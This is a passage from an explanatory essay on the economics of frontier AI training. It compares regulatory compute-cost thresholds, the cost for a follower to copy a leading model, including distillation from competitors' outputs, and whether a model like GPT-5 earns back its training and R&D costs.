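Two exceptions in the older texts could have changed these answers. SB 1047 had a lower threshold for fine-tuning somebody else's covered model, at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million. If the developer had spent its $60 million on such fine-tuning, the bill would have covered it. The original RAISE Act had a $5 million threshold for models made by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one. A $60 million model distilled from a frontier model would have counted as a frontier model. But the act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so it would have covered this developer only after its second one.

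In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a rule that comes closer to measuring a company's whole research effort. It would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ FLOP, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI R&D. The imaginary developer meets the FLOP threshold, but whether it meets the spending threshold depends on its other costs. Its total R&D spending would be about $1.1 billion if computing made up the same share as in Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of OpenAI's 2025 spending, and about $0.8 billion if it had MiniMax's ratio of staff to computing costs. A rule like this would need to define R&D as carefully as the earlier bills defined compute cost.

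The spending test also closes a gap in the two state laws, whose stricter duties don't apply to a company that has raised billions but sold little. Their FLOP threshold leaves another gap. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Anthropic has reportedly said that most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10²⁶. If those figures are right, some of the most capable models fall outside both laws' definition of a frontier model, while the older GPT-4.5 falls inside it. Newsom raised a similar problem with SB 1047 in his veto message, warning that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

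Under SB 1047, the definition of cost would also have affected fines. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, penalties for serious harm could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences. For a model that cost $490 million to train, as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the maximum first fine would have been $49 million.

### What does it cost to copy the frontier?

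The first developer to reach a new level of ability has to pay for ideas that fail. A follower can skip some of that exploration. Denain and Wu write that the follower can read publications and hear rumours, train on a leading model's outputs, or study the model's behaviour to work out how the developer built it. Sometimes it is enough to know that something works, because the follower can then concentrate on that approach.

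Copying the imaginary developer's model would therefore cost between $60 million and $600 million, if the copier uses the same chips and is equally efficient. The lower figure assumes that the copier needs no experiments and gets everything right the first time. Readers who took DeepSeek's $6 million as the price of catching up with US developers made this assumption, usually without noticing. The upper figure assumes that the copier learns nothing from the pioneer. A copier that waits can also pay less for the final run, because the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling.

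If followers save on exploration, final training runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, with 22.6% compared with OpenAI's 9.6%. There is more direct evidence in Anthropic's disclosure, cited by Denain and Wu, that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of output at $15 per million tokens (invented but plausible numbers), they would have cost about $390,000 in total. MiniMax's R&D compute cost $141 million over the year that Denain and Wu studied, so buying a competitor's outputs can be very cheap compared with doing the research.

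Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern, because its share was 12.3%, not much above OpenAI's, even though it was also behind the frontier. Denain and Wu mention Andon Labs' finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which might mean that Z.ai trained it on Claude's outputs. They give this little weight, because the model could have learned to do so from AI-generated text on the web.

In the imaginary case, a follower with a $60 million final run would spend about $265 million in total on R&D compute at MiniMax's share, or about $490 million at Z.ai's. The difference comes mostly from MiniMax's Hailuo video models, so it may not reflect how much each company copied. Without those models, the 90% interval for MiniMax's share is 6.4% to 23.5%, which includes both of the other companies' shares. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to support or reject the catch-up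 story, and suggest that business models and incentives may explain part of the difference.

For a company that wants to lead, the pioneer's full R&D spending is the better guide, because the company has nobody to copy. The cost of the final training run is useful mainly as a lower bound on what a follower will spend. The purchase price of a cluster matters only if the follower can't rent one.

### Does a model earn back its cost?

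Dario Amodei has argued that AI models can be profitable even while the companies that make them lose money. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* reports his example. A model trained in 2023 for $100 million brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the company also spends $1 billion on the next model, so it loses $800 million, although the first model earned twice what it cost. The first two rows below come from his example. The third continues the pattern, and the fourth assumes that spending then stops growing.

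| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Spending on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

The company loses money whenever its spending on training grows by a larger factor than each model earns back:

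result = last year's training cost × (revenue ÷ training cost − yearly growth in training cost)

In 2024 this gives $100 million × (2 − 10), or −$800 million. A model that earns twice its cost can fund a company's growth only if training spending grows less than twofold each year.

The argument is valid, but it depends on the numbers. Revenue also has to pay for inference. With a gross margin of 30%, revenue of $200 million leaves $60 million, which doesn't cover a $100 million training run. The model would need a 50% margin to break even. Dubach adds in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that customers must keep paying for each improvement, and that free competitors can shorten the time in which a company can charge a high price for an expensive model. If one generation disappoints, the company will already have spent the larger sum on it.

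Sevilla and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. They estimated revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion. Whether that was enough depends on which costs GPT-5 has to repay:

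| Cost charged to GPT-5 | Amount | Gross profit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, from its estimated FLOP | $0.1 billion | +$1.9 billion |
| Four times the final run | $0.4 billion | +$1.6 billion |
| 40% of OpenAI's R&D between the releases of o3 and GPT-5 | $2 billion | 0 |
| All of that R&D | $5 billion | −$3 billion |

On these figures, Amodei's claim holds for GPT-5 if we count only the final training run as its cost, and fails if we count all the R&D from the months before its release. GPT-5 breaks even if at least 60% of that R&D belongs to other models. That is possible, since OpenAI was also working on video and on GPT-5's successors. But GPT-5 also benefited from earlier research, which the $5 billion R&D figure excludes.

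The profit measure also matters. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that staff outside R&D cost another $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and offices and administration $0.2 billion. These costs bring their median estimate of the operating margin before R&D to −5%, so by this measure GPT-5 didn't earn back even the cost of its final run. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $1.2 billion. Sevilla and colleagues still prefer gross profit as a long-run guide, because marketing costs usually grow more slowly than sales.

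The first version of their estimates, in January 2026, put the gross margin at 50%, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*. In March, after feedback from people familiar with the matter, they raised their estimate of inference costs and cut the margin to about 30%. The conclusion holds either way, because even a 50% margin gives a gross profit of $3 billion, well short of $5 billion. Free users accounted for 40 to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending, and counting that share as marketing would raise gross profit to roughly $4 billion, still below $5 billion.

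A stronger objection is that four months is too short, because customers don't leave when a new version comes out. Sevilla and colleagues therefore added GPT-5.2, the next version, which had been the main model for three months. That raised gross profit to about $4 billion but also raised R&D costs to more than $7 billion. They suggested that the three versions together might break even after another three months. OpenAI was then earning roughly $0.7 billion a month in gross profit, so four or five months looks more realistic, and by then the company would have spent billions more on later models.

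OpenAI may still have been right to train GPT-5. Money already spent on research is gone whether or not the final run goes ahead. If the imaginary developer has finished its experiments and expects $80 million of gross profit from the model, it should spend the remaining $60 million on the final run, even though the profit won't cover the full $600 million. The final-run cost is the right figure for that decision. Investors deciding whether to fund the company's next few years of research need the full R&D spending, including staff and data.

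More recent accounts are more favorable to Amodei's side of the argument. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its computing costs grew about fivefold. In the later quarter, its revenue was $17.0 billion and it spent $9.9 billion on computing, including research for unreleased models. The company still reported an operating loss of $567 million, but only because it recorded $2.0 billion for matching donations to charity. Without that expense, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion after paying for all of its R&D.
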